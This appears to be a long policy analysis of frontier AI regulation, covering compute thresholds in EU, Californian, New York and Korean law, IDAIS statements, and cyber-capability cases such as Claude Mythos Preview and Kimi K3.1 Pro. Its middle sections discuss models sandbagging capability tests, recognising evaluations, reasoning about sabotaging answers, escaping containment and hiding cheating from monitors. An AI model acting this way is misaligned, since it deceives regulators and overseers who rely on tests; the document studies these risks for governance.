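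The Commission disagrees, and told Soares that the duties last "from the start of its large pre-training run until its retirement". A sensible argument for this reading is that the notification rule takes effect before training ends, and a duty to assess risks would mean little if it began only on the day of release. People familiar with the planned investigations told Bloomberg that the incidents could count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *Beyond Training* also cites a legal analysis which concludes that the Act covers AI systems a company uses internally, with narrow exceptions. It is still unresolved whether a cybersecurity test that attacks a real company counts as only a test.

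Virkkunen's claim is therefore right about models that Europeans can buy, but unproven for the models that worried people in 2026. Even if the Commission wins the argument, a recall is a poor remedy for a model that nobody has released. Harshvardhan Pandit, who studies AI accountability at Trinity College Dublin, notes that a company can say it has shut down one model and is using another. He suggests that regulators could restrict a developer's internet access until it fixes the problem, which would have addressed these incidents more directly.

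### From California's veto to its 2025 law

California's legislature passed SB 1047 in August 2024, but the bill did not become law. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP at a computing cost of more than $100 million. Before training, a developer would have needed a written safety protocol and a way to shut the model down completely. The developer could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. The bill would have been the closest American law to the Ditchley and Beijing proposals, although it would not have required developers to get a regulator's permission.

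Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected to the threshold itself, writing that a rule for only the largest and most expensive models could create "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might prove just as dangerous. He also complained that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. Industry opponents had instead argued mainly that the bill would expose developers to liability for what other people did with their models and would discourage open release.

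Newsom then asked a group of experts for advice, which led to the report by Bommasani and colleagues. Exactly a year after the veto, he signed a narrower law, SB 53, which kept the 10²⁶ threshold but dropped the ban on unreasonably risky releases. The computation counted toward the threshold includes fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below it by moving computation into the later stages of training.

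Any developer above the threshold must publish basic information about a new model when releasing it. It must also report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent danger of death or serious injury. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must also publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they decide whether a model could cause a catastrophe. The law defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. These developers must also regularly send the state a summary of the risks from models they use internally. It is unclear how far European law applies at that stage of development.

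SB 53 makes promises like those in the companies' own frameworks enforceable, but lets the companies decide what to promise. A developer can lower its own standards as long as it publishes the change and its reasons within 30 days. The penalties are also small, at most $1 million per violation. That is 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $500 million, and a far smaller share for the leading developers. The European maximum for the same company would be at least €15 million. Under SB 1047, the maximum for a first violation that caused serious harm would have been 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used to train the model. That would have been more than $10 million, because the bill covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train.

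### New York and South Korea

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with a ban on releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, similar to the ban Newsom had rejected. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December on condition that the legislature bring it closer to SB 53, and the resulting amendments removed the ban. The amended law requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. A new office in the state's financial regulator will oversee these developers. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

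South Korea's AI Basic Act has applied since 22 January 2026. The statute left the threshold to a government decree, which set it at 10²⁶ FLOP of training compute. To be covered, a model must also use the most advanced technology and have a serious effect on people's lives, safety or rights. A company whose model meets these criteria must identify and reduce risks over the system's life, set up accident monitoring, and send the results to the science ministry.

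The ministry can order a company to correct a violation and fine it up to 30 million won if it ignores the order. That is less than the $48,000 it costs to run 1,000 H100 chips for a day at $2 per chip-hour. The ministry also promised a grace period of at least a year before it would impose fines. Because the fine is trivial for a large foreign developer, any pressure on one will have to come from the order and the publicity.

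### Why legislators still choose computation

These laws depend on developers knowing the size of a training run in advance. The European notice is due within two weeks, and SB 53 applies to a developer as soon as it begins a large enough run. The cost of computation also effectively exempts small firms. At $2 per chip-hour, the 56 million chip-hours needed for 10²⁶ FLOP cost about $112 million, close to the separate cost threshold in SB 1047.

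Computation also leaves evidence outside the company. Large training runs need buildings, electricity and specialised chips, and cloud providers already record chip-hours for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes software that identified AI training from power use and network traffic with 95 per cent accuracy across ten types of model. The customers in that experiment were not trying to hide their activity, and accuracy falls when a developer spreads the work over several providers. A regulator could still use such evidence to check a developer's figures, but none of the laws has yet made use of it.

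### Why the count can miss a dangerous model

Developers keep finding ways to get more ability out of each operation. Suppose training methods become three times as efficient every year. An ability that took 10²⁶ FLOP in late 2023 would then take a ninth as much after two years and a twenty-seventh after three:

10²⁶ ÷ 3³ ≈ 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP

By late 2026, a developer could build a model with the abilities that the American order was meant to cover while using less training compute than even the European threshold. The model would no longer be at the frontier, but it would be just as able to help someone make a weapon as an older model with the same abilities. This matters less if society has adapted in the meantime, for instance by fixing the software flaws that the older model could find, but biological defences probably improve more slowly.

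A model can also do more if it computes for longer while answering, and none of the laws in the table counts that computation. The 400-billion-parameter model performs about two operations per parameter, or 800 billion in total, for each token it produces. If its developer lets it write a million tokens on a problem instead of a thousand, it does a thousand times as much work, but its training total stays the same. *Beyond Training* suggests that an ability which needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in a model that answers at once might need only 10²⁴ in one that makes many attempts or reasons at length. This figure is illustrative, not measured, but even a gap a tenth as large would carry a model across the European threshold.

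The researcher Sara Hooker argues that the relationship between training computation and risk is unstable, and that risk does not rise steadily with computation. If so, a larger model could be safer than a smaller one, and any threshold legislators chose would be arbitrary. Defenders of thresholds can answer that the relationship only needs to hold roughly, and only for models trained with the most computation. A threshold used as a first filter has to catch most of the models worth examining, and the most capable models so far have come from developers with enormous amounts of computation.

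That defence is weaker for a law than for a filter. If a harmless model is above the threshold, its developer has to do some unnecessary paperwork. But the laws in California, New York and South Korea place no duties on the developer of a dangerous model below the threshold for that model, even if the developer knows about the danger. In the EU, the Commission can extend the duties to such a model by designating it, but only after someone has noticed the danger.

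### Raising the threshold or adding capability tests

Researchers led by Erben recommend raising the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and reviewing it periodically. This would match the threshold in the American states and South Korea, and would exempt models that have become ordinary. The Act lets the Commission change the figure by a delegated act, which takes effect unless the European Parliament or the member states object. The Act includes no formula for revising the figure, and every revision will probably lead to a dispute with companies whose models fall just above or below the threshold.

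Raising the threshold does not cover efficient models that stay below it, so other researchers propose using compute alongside other measures. Pistillo and colleagues would keep the threshold but add capability evaluations and monitoring after release. Watson proposes replacing the single figure with a weighted score that includes other sources of ability. This score would track capability more closely, but companies would dispute the weights, and a developer could not calculate a model's score before training it.

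The California expert report compared thresholds based on the developer's size, the model's cost, its performance in tests, and its effects in use. Bommasani and colleagues found computation the most attractive measure of cost, but thought that for most purposes it worked best combined with other measures. They thought test results and observed effects seemed promising for safety rules, despite practical problems. They considered general measures of a developer's size mostly undesirable, because a small company can build a powerful model. They also urged legislators to choose a measure that suits the rule's aim, and to provide for updating it.

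SB 53 follows this advice only in part. It adds revenue as a second measure alongside computation, but revenue is the type of measure the experts liked least. A well-funded start-up with few customers could spend $112 million on a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP without having to publish a safety framework. The state's technology department must recommend changes to the definitions every year from 2027, so the legislature will have regular chances to reconsider them.

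The European system comes closest to the combination that Bommasani and colleagues preferred. It uses training compute to identify which models to examine, the code's tiers then depend on what a model can do, and the regulator can designate models that fall below the compute threshold. Its main weakness is that developers of models below 10²⁵ FLOP do not have to run the dangerous-capability tests that would justify a designation. Requiring those tests for every model would remove much of the reason for a compute threshold, since small developers would have to pay for them too. Requiring them only for models that do well on cheap general benchmarks would cost less, but would miss the specialised models that Newsom had in mind.

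## The 2025 Shanghai dialogue and the reliability of capability tests

Every proposal to supplement compute thresholds with capability tests depends on those tests being accurate. The fourth IDAIS meeting, held in Shanghai on 22–25 July 2025, was about deception by AI systems, which is a reason to doubt their accuracy. The participants in Beijing had already put deception on their list of red lines.

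The Safe AI Forum organised the meeting with the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, just before the city's World AI Conference. IDAIS's page *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world to mitigate extreme risks* lists 32 signatories, including Geoffrey Hinton, all four of the Ditchley conveners, Sam Bowman of Anthropic and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of the Chinese developer Stepfun. Two more work at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a state-affiliated think tank that evaluates AI safety, advises on policy and helps set standards. Their signatures suggest that the argument had reached people who work on China's rules, though they do not bind the Chinese government.

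### What the signatories claimed and demanded

The signatories wrote that some AI systems already show the "capability and propensity" to undermine their makers' efforts to keep them safe and under control, meaning that the systems can do this and tend to when they have the chance. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on the Shanghai events points out that earlier IDAIS statements had treated such risks as largely a matter for the future. Concordia AI's chief executive was also a signatory. The signatories were more cautious about the worst outcome, writing of increasing evidence that advanced *future* systems *may* deceive people and escape human control.

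They made three demands. Governments should require safety assurance from developers of advanced models, including rigorous evaluations, red-teaming (attacks by friendly testers) and monitoring before and after release. The international community should agree on verifiable red lines, with an international body to coordinate standards and checks. Researchers should develop systems that are safe by design, so that developers do not have to add safeguards afterwards.

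The Beijing list mostly forbade abilities. Concordia AI calls the new red lines "behavioral", and the organisers describe them as actions that AI must never take. The change makes practical sense, because a model that writes excellent software will probably also be good at breaking into it, and few developers would give up the first ability to remove the second. A rule against attacking anyone lets developers keep both abilities. But such a rule is harder to test in advance, because a model that behaves well in a thousand trials may still misbehave when nobody is testing it.

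Models that are safe by design would reduce the need for tests, but they are a long way off. The Decoder's report on a research agenda that scientists drew up in Singapore that spring describes several candidates. Some are restricted to one field or unable to act on their own. Others would come with a mathematical proof of what they can and cannot do, but work on these is at an early stage.

The scientists presented their statement to senior Chinese officials and technology executives, as they had in Beijing. This time the organisers did not report that the officials were enthusiastic.

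### How a misleading test defeats a threshold

Heron, the hypothetical model from the discussion of the Venice framework, shows the problem. The regulator's early-warning threshold was a break-in on the practice network in more than 10 per cent of attempts, and Heron managed 18 per cent. Suppose now that Heron identifies the practice network as a test in a share *r* of its attempts, and that it then fails on purpose. The testers will measure

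observed rate = 18% × (1 − r)

which falls below 10 per cent once *r* is more than four ninths, or about 44 per cent. A model that spots only half its tests would score 9 per cent and stay in the lightly regulated tier.

Running more tests would not help if a model underperforms whenever it detects one. A rare ability may not show up in 50 attempts but probably will in 5,000, whereas extra attempts by a model that detects the test would only measure its reduced performance more precisely. The mistake is also serious in a tiered scheme, because the early result determines how closely anyone examines the model later. If Heron tested below the threshold, its developer would not have to write a safety case, so the independent experts who might have noticed the problem would have none to review.

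Researchers have produced deliberate underperformance, which they call sandbagging, in the laboratory. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which models scored lower than usual on capability tests after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions on their use. In one test, OpenAI's o3 model answered questions about dangerous subjects after reading that a good result might cause it to lose the knowledge. Its written reasoning included the possibility that the task was a test and the question of whether to sabotage its answers in order to be deployed.

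### Experiments on whether models notice tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. The simplest way to measure it is to give a model transcripts of both and ask which are which. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026) summarises an early study of this type, in which frontier models did better than chance but even the best did worse than a simple human baseline.

Newer work suggests that such results depend a good deal on the researchers' methods. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark from the tests that developers currently report and from transcripts of real use. They confirmed that frontier models can often recognise a test, but found that 11.25 per cent of the variation in the measurements came from which model had written the real-use transcripts, enough to change the models' ranking. Instructions that brought out the ability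 well in one model sometimes did no better than chance in another. A low awareness score may therefore mean only that the researchers used the wrong instructions.

The benchmark also measures how easily models can recognise a particular test. This use may matter more to regulators, who could check a test this way before making a legal duty depend on it.

*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares how often models showed signs of suspecting a test in ordinary safety evaluations, in real traffic, and in simulated deployments, which are tests made to resemble real use. Traditional tests of whether a model follows its developer's intentions produced such signs roughly 100 to 1,000 times as often as real traffic. In the simulated deployments, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic.

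If a model voiced suspicion in one of every 10,000 real conversations, it would do so in between one in 100 and one in ten of the traditional tests, but in at most about one in 3,800 simulated conversations. The actual gap may be wider, because many of the apparent false alarms in real conversations came from users who were informally testing the model or wanted help with school assignments.

This is encouraging because it shows that testers can remove much of the difference. But one of the measures counts only suspicions that a model states, so it would miss a model that reacted to a test without saying so. Simulating ordinary use is also a poor way to test whether a model could rob a bank, because ordinary users rarely ask it to.

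### Whether noticing a test changes behaviour

A model could recognise every test without changing its behaviour. Better evidence that awareness matters comes from experiments that alter a model's awareness and measure the effect on its behaviour. Schoen and colleagues did this in 2025 with tests designed to catch models acting covertly against their instructions. *Xeno-Interpretability* reports that models that reasoned explicitly about being tested could take fewer covert actions, and that removing this reasoning could make covert actions more common. A good result on such a test may therefore be partly due to the model's awareness of being tested, and a regulator who saw only the score could not tell how much.

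The effect is not uniform across models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) repeated several kinds of awareness experiment on 37 open models. Of 15 correlations between the measures, only one was statistically significant. A model's ability to detect tests was a poor predictor of most of the other things that researchers have called evaluation awareness. The exception was a correlation of −0.79 between detecting tests and resisting the influence of a safety-related framing, which means that the models that detected tests best tended to be swayed most by such a framing. This held for both small and large models.

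A general statement such as "the model shows low evaluation awareness" is therefore almost useless for threshold rules. A developer would have to show that the model's performance on the test used to apply the threshold does not depend on whether it detects that it is being tested.

### The sceptics' reading

Sceptics have several good objections to the claim that models deceive their makers. The best known is that researchers' instructions may prompt the deception. In experiments that Apollo Research published in December 2024, the prompt told models to pursue a goal as if nothing else mattered, and some schemed to do so. LawAI, a legal think tank, notes that the models still showed all the same behaviours, though less often, when Apollo left out the words about nothing else mattering. It concludes that nobody yet knows how likely a model is to act this way without unwise prompting.

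Another objection is that "deception" attributes human motives to a program that produces text. MIRI, a research group that campaigns against developing superintelligent AI, is open to this criticism in *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, which takes the experiments by Schoen and colleagues to show that models act innocently in order to pass tests. The experiments are stronger evidence of a change in behaviour than of a purpose behind it. Bengio and colleagues avoid the problem by defining deception as behaviour that systematically produces false beliefs in others, without assuming anything about consciousness.

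Regulators applying a threshold rule don't need to know the motive either. If a model's score understates what it can do, they put it in the wrong tier, whether the cause is a hidden aim or a habit picked up in training. So this objection justifies careful language, but it gives little reason to trust the tests.

The sceptics have a stronger argument when they point out that the observed behaviour is crude. Bengio and colleagues agree that models which try to get around oversight in the laboratory usually fail in basic ways or get caught. They also report that some experts expect monitoring to catch dangerous behaviour, or doubt that AI will ever have the abilities needed to escape human control. But researchers can only describe the attempts they caught, so they would report no skilful ones whether none occurred or the tests missed them.

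Events in 2026 weakened the objection that models misbehave only in artificial scenarios. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio’s speech at the UN Security Council* on 23 September, Bengio said that companies' AI agents had, against instructions, escaped containment to cheat on their tasks, tried to evade detection, launched coordinated attacks on other computers and changed their answers to hide the cheating. The break-in at Hugging Face, for example, had a real victim.

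Even so, that break-in happened during testing and provides little evidence of how often models would do such things in ordinary use. It also complicates the usual assumption that models behave better when watched. A model pursuing a high score may behave worse in a test than in its normal work, so testers can't assume that every error makes a model look safer than it is.

### What the International AI Safety Report concludes

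The closest thing to an agreed scientific view is the International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned at Bletchley and which Bengio chairs. More than 100 experts contributed to the second edition, published in February 2026. Over 30 countries and international bodies, including China but not the United States, nominated members of its advisory panel. Hinton, Stuart Russell, Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang, who have all taken part in the dialogues, served as senior advisers. The report makes no policy recommendations, which probably made it easier for so many governments to take part.

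Bengio and colleagues conclude that it has become harder to test models reliably before release. Models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the scoring, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected.

Deception is only part of what they call the "evaluation gap", the difference between how a model performs in tests and what it does in the world. Some tests do not measure what they are supposed to. For instance, a model can use a shortcut to pick the right answer to a multiple-choice question and score higher than its ability warrants. Other tests measure one thing well but miss another. In one study, researchers adjusted models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice or endorsing conspiracy theories, but their benchmark scores hardly changed.

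These errors can make a model's score too high or too low. Shortcuts on a biology exam can put a harmless model above the threshold, much as novices' large gains on computer-based biology problems did not carry over to the laboratory. A dangerous model can stay below the threshold by sandbagging. A regulator therefore can't correct for unreliable tests just by lowering every threshold by some safe amount.

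Bengio and colleagues find it difficult to say how capable a model would have to be before the risk of losing control of it justified compulsory safeguards. Even if governments agreed on a level, it would be hard to tell when a model had reached it, because several abilities might combine in ways that nobody understands well. Someone who set separate limits for hacking, planning and deception could approve a dangerous model because it was below all three.

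The report is also relevant to the Beijing demand that developers prove their systems safe. Unlike engineers in mature industries, computer scientists cannot yet give robust, quantified assurances that a system will avoid a particular harmful behaviour. Training models not to evade oversight has so far reduced evasion but not eliminated it, and penalising evasion can teach a model to produce output that the monitor does not catch.

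The report covers only evidence published before December 2025. It judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control permanently, and that agents could not yet work on their own for long. The escapes of 2026 involved newer models, so that reassurance is out of date, but the warnings about testing still apply.

Developers can partly compensate for weak tests by adding safeguards when the results are inconclusive. In 2025, several did this for new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. OpenAI used the same reasoning in its decision on Astra in 2026. This approach offers no protection when a test gives a clear negative result that is wrong.

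### The Singapore research agendas

While the IDAIS scientists asked governments for rules, a larger group tried to agree on the research those rules would need. The group met in Singapore in 2025 and published its conclusions that May. According to Euronews (2025), OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and Meta took part, along with representatives of 11 countries, including the United States and China. Companies and governments that would not agree to red lines could still support a list of research topics, because it did not commit them to restraint.

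*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, from the Singapore Conference on AI, divides safety research into assessing risks, building trustworthy systems and controlling systems after release. In the section on assessment, measurement is the way to find out whether a risk has crossed a threshold that requires action. The section recommends more precise and repeatable measurements, and tools that let outside auditors confirm a developer's results. Li and colleagues' finding that the choice of transcripts can reorder a ranking shows that the field was still far from meeting these modest goals a year later.

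The group met again in 2026, and its steering committee included Bengio, Russell and Yao as well as the head of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) argues that competitors can share some safety research with little harm to themselves, as Boeing and Airbus do with information on aviation safety. The comparison works well for testing methods, which help every developer and reveal few secrets, but less well for test results, which may show rivals what a developer's next model can do.

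The new edition, Singapore AISI's *Singapore Consensus 2026* (2026), also contains principles for safe systems. Three cover testing and deployment, including resistance to attack and stability when many AI agents interact. Four more cover a system already in use: assurance while it runs, the ability to interrupt it, legibility and human oversight. The emphasis on systems in use makes sense if tests before release can mislead. Monitoring a model in use avoids some of the artificiality of a test, and an operator who can interrupt the model can respond to a failure without having predicted it. Neither safeguard is guaranteed for an open-weight model running on other people's computers.

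### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The demand for red lines reached a much wider public two months after Shanghai, when the Nobel Peace Prize winner Maria Ressa announced the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations in New York on 22 September 2025. More than 200 prominent people had signed it, including ten Nobel laureates. Hinton and Bengio signed, as did Mary Robinson, who had attended the Venice dialogue, and Wojciech Zaremba, a co-founder of OpenAI. The signatories asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines by the end of 2026, and to have the red lines in operation by then with strong enforcement.

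The signatories interpreted the evidence as the Shanghai scientists did. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* states that some advanced systems have already "exhibited deceptive and harmful behavior" while companies give them more freedom to act. Its list of dangers is much longer than the Beijing one and includes engineered pandemics, disinformation, the manipulation of children, mass unemployment and violations of human rights.

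The long list probably helped attract signatures, but it would make an agreement harder to write. Governments can forbid a model that helps someone build a biological weapon, but no single model causes mass unemployment, so it is unclear what a red line against it would prohibit or whom inspectors would check. The call leaves the choice of red lines to governments, whereas the Beijing scientists had at least proposed five.

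In early December 2026, less than four weeks before the deadline, governments had not reached such an agreement. The deadline is especially hard to meet because the red lines in the call must be "clear and verifiable". A state that signed would have to trust tests of models in other countries, often by testers it had not chosen. A model that can recognise its own developer's tests may also recognise a foreign inspector's.

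## The April 2026 London dialogue and its cyber thresholds

The fifth IDAIS meeting took place at the Royal Society in London on 17–19 April 2026. The Safe AI Forum and the University of Oxford's Martin AI Governance Initiative hosted it, and all four Ditchley conveners signed the resulting statement, according to Tsinghua IIIS's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026). The scientists proposed legally binding capability thresholds for cyberattacks. Their statement was mainly about people using models to do harm, whereas the Shanghai statement was about models deceiving their makers.

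### Why the scientists turned to misuse

The signatories argue that AI strengthens malicious groups because it lets less skilled people cause harm and increases the harm that anyone can cause, for instance by letting an attacker hit many targets at once. Their examples are attacks that shut down hospitals, water supplies, power grids, financial markets or air traffic control.

They also forecast that, "on current trajectories", non-state actors "with minimal capacity" would gain "certain state-level cyberattack capabilities within the next year". They thought some damage was already likely because preparations had lagged, but that urgent action could keep it from harming society as a whole. They mentioned loss of control over AI only near the end, among the broader risks ahead.

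Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) gives the full text in English and an official Chinese translation, and the two differ on who counts as a non-state actor. The English covers individuals, criminal groups and other "non-governmental entities", while the Chinese covers anyone acting without a government's authorisation. A private company that hacks under contract to a state would therefore be a non-state actor under the English definition but not the Chinese one. The English puts the stakes at trillions of dollars and millions of lives, and the Chinese puts them at hundreds of billions of dollars and tens of millions of lives, so neither pair of figures can be a careful estimate.

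The signatories ask the United States and China in particular to coordinate. The focus on non-state actors makes this politically easier, because both governments can agree to keep hacking tools from criminals without giving up their own.

### How the cyber thresholds would work

Put in order, the signatories' measures against cyberattacks would work like this:

1. Governments and developers jointly set a threshold of cyber ability.
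2. A model that may reach it goes through testing before release. The leading AI countries build their own capacity to run such tests.
3. If the results warrant it, the developer delays wider release.
4. During the delay, "validated defenders" use the model to find and repair flaws in their software.
5. When the developer releases a model with the most advanced abilities, it checks users' identities and monitors for misuse.

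The earlier IDAIS statements proposed registers and red lines. The London statement mentions neither, and under its proposal a model above the threshold may eventually reach the public. This makes the proposal easier for a company to accept. It is also easier to apply than the Beijing red line on cyberattacks, because a regulator only has to decide when and to whom the developer may offer a model, not whether the model may exist.

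The signatories wanted the thresholds "codified through a legal compact rather than voluntary commitments alone", but they did not explain what a legal compact is. The Chinese text uses a term that literally means "legal contract". The compact could be a treaty between states, a law that governments draft with the industry, or a contract between a government and each developer. The choice matters because a contract binds only the companies that sign it, and a national law would not by itself stop a developer abroad from releasing a similar model.

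The statement also does not specify the threshold, how long the delay would last or who would end it. A cyber threshold would be more closely tied to the danger than the compute thresholds in most current laws, but it would depend on tests, which have all the weaknesses that worried the Shanghai participants.

The signatories considered delays particularly important for open-weight models because their release cannot be undone.

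### Tiers for biology

For biology, the signatories proposed several tiers of oversight modelled on the four biosafety levels that laboratories use. Level 1 covers work with harmless microbes, and level 4 covers viruses such as Ebola, which researchers handle in sealed suits or cabinets. Each level adds precautions to the one below.

In the AI version, the authorities would get early access to any model that might substantially help with a dangerous pathogen. They would test how much it helped experts and novices, so that "consequential judgements are not left to developers alone". Until other defences improve, only vetted users, such as researchers at approved institutions, would have access to the most dangerous biological capabilities and data. The signatories did not define the tiers or say what each would require.

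The comparison with laboratories works well for graduated precautions but less well for deciding which tier applies, because a laboratory usually knows which virus it will handle, whereas a developer finds out what its model can do by testing it.

The signatories wrote that frontier models had gone in two years from performing well below PhD-level experts to outperforming them at planning experiments and solving laboratory problems. They were more cautious about practical work, claiming only that models of mid-2025 could help non-experts with "some steps", which fits the mixed results of the trial by Hong and colleagues.

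For open-weight models, they recommended removing dangerous biological knowledge from the training data, one of the few precautions that stay with a model after release. They expected this to slow the spread of dangerous abilities but not to be enough on its own in the long run. They also wanted mandatory checks on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA, which would apply regardless of which model a customer had used.

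### Claude Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

On 7 April, ten days before the London meeting, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose model that it would not release to the public because of the model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Anthropic had thus already done much of what the scientists would propose for cyberattacks. The London statement refers to flaws in "every major operating system and browser", which closely matches Anthropic's description of what the model had found. The case probably influenced the proposal, but it can't show that a company followed the proposal, because Anthropic acted first.

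Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes three of the discoveries. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash a machine by connecting to it. Another had gone unnoticed for 16 years in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times. The model also combined several flaws in the Linux kernel to turn an ordinary user's access into complete control of the machine.

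Project Glasswing gave the model to eleven launch partners, among them Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free use and donated $4 million to open-source security groups. In June it added about 150 organisations, after several weeks of work with its partners and the American government (Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026)).

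| London proposal | What happened with Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Governments and developers set a threshold together | Anthropic decided alone, and its safety policy had no threshold for cyberattacks |
| Testing before release | Anthropic tested the model, and so did a British government institute |
| Delayed release | Anthropic withheld the model with no fixed end date |
| Early access for verified defenders | About 50 organisations at first, then about 150 more |
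| Sharing information about flaws | Anthropic told the software's maintainers and promised a public report within 90 days |
| A legal compact | None |

The practical steps match well, but the legal ones hardly match at all. Anthropic discussed the model with American officials, but it chose the defenders, set the terms and could have released the model at any time. The company suggested that an independent body might eventually be better suited to such work.

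Sceptics suspected Anthropic of overstating what Mythos could do, since a model too dangerous to release is also good publicity. With the Seoul frameworks, the usual suspicion is that a company will understate its model's capabilities. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes one sceptic who said that it "smells overhyped" and complained that outsiders could not evaluate it. Anthropic partly answered this complaint by publishing cryptographic hashes of its unreleased findings. These digital fingerprints will let the company prove later that it already knew about a flaw, without giving attackers the details now.

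Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), launched at Bletchley under an earlier name, tested Claude Mythos Preview and found a significant improvement on simulated attacks with many steps. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* calls the model a step up from earlier ones in a field that was already improving rapidly. The test independently supported Anthropic's claim, but AISI had no power to delay or release the model.

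The public got access to a model of the same class nine weeks later, on 9 June, when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 with safeguards against misuse. Anthropic also released Mythos 5 that day, but only to selected users. Three days later it withdrew both models after the American government ordered it to bar foreign nationals. Under a compact, the company would at least have known in advance when the government would intervene.

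### How far ahead Mythos was

Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence in June. It treats separately two skills that an attack needs. The first is finding a vulnerability, which is a weakness in a program. The second is developing an exploit, which is a way to use that weakness, for example to run the attacker's own code.

For exploits, researchers at Epoch AI combined about fifteen benchmarks into one index and compared each model with the trend since early 2025. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some people had judged the two models equal, partly because they compared GPT-5.5 with an early version of Mythos Preview, and partly because both models scored near the maximum on several older tests.

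The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Newly recorded serious vulnerabilities at 21 notable organisations were 142 per cent above the 2025 baseline in April and 262 per cent above it in May. But Glasswing also sharply increased spending on the search, so earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. In curl, a heavily checked piece of software that other AI tools had already scanned, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

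Epoch AI concludes that the model was clearly a large advance in developing exploits. Its main advantages in finding flaws were probably fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered, which are useful because people have to check the reported flaws.

The review implies that a threshold based on exploits would have separated Mythos Preview from its predecessors, but one based on finding flaws might not have. A cyber threshold also has to specify which version of a model it applies to, and it needs tests that the best models have not already mastered. Even then, whether GPT-5.5, which OpenAI launched without causing a catastrophe, should have been delayed too would be a political decision.

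### An open-weight model with less hacking data

On 23 October the Chinese developer Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3.1 Pro and promised to publish its weights by 4 November. Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily late in training. It traced the rise to security material in the general training data and to security tasks in reinforcement learning. It removed both but kept ordinary programming tasks (Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

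Moonshot then measured the effect. Its test used recently disclosed flaws in real software, including the Linux kernel. The model received the source code, the finished program and a short hint, and had three attempts to make the program run code of its choosing. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports the results:

| Model | Tasks solved |
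|---|---|
| Kimi K3, the predecessor | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash, a rival open model | 85.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, without the data removal | 90.5% |

Removing the data doubled the model's failures, from 9.5 to 19 per cent of tasks. But this erased only 9.5 of the 57.2 points that the unfiltered version had gained over Kimi K3, about a sixth. Most of the gain must have come from something else, presumably general programming skill, since working out why a program crashes helps someone make it crash on purpose.

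Few developers have published such a comparison, and Moonshot deserves credit for it even though the result is discouraging. The result gives no evidence about whether filtering works better for biology. The London scientists hoped it would, and it may, because facts about particular pathogens are easier to separate from the rest of a model's knowledge.

Moonshot also aims not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). In practice, it compared K3.1 Pro with closed models that had been public for at least three months. This rule has the same weakness as Reflection's comparison with an existing open model, because the capability it permits rises whenever a closed model improves. The comparison also doesn't account for the difference between a closed model with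 filters and an open one without them.

In December, AISI independently tested Kimi K3.1 Pro and Claude Mythos 5 on three new "cyber ranges", simulated networks for practising attacks (*Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5*, 2026). On a small corporate network, Kimi completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts and Mythos 5 in two. On a harder version, Kimi succeeded once and Mythos 5 came close. Neither model took over the hardest range (Martin (2026), in *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

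Three successes in ten attempts show that a downloadable model can do this kind of work, but ten attempts are too few to rank the models. By a standard calculation, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 7 to 65 per cent. Kimi refused none of the tasks, AISI did not have to modify it, and each successful attack cost about $42.

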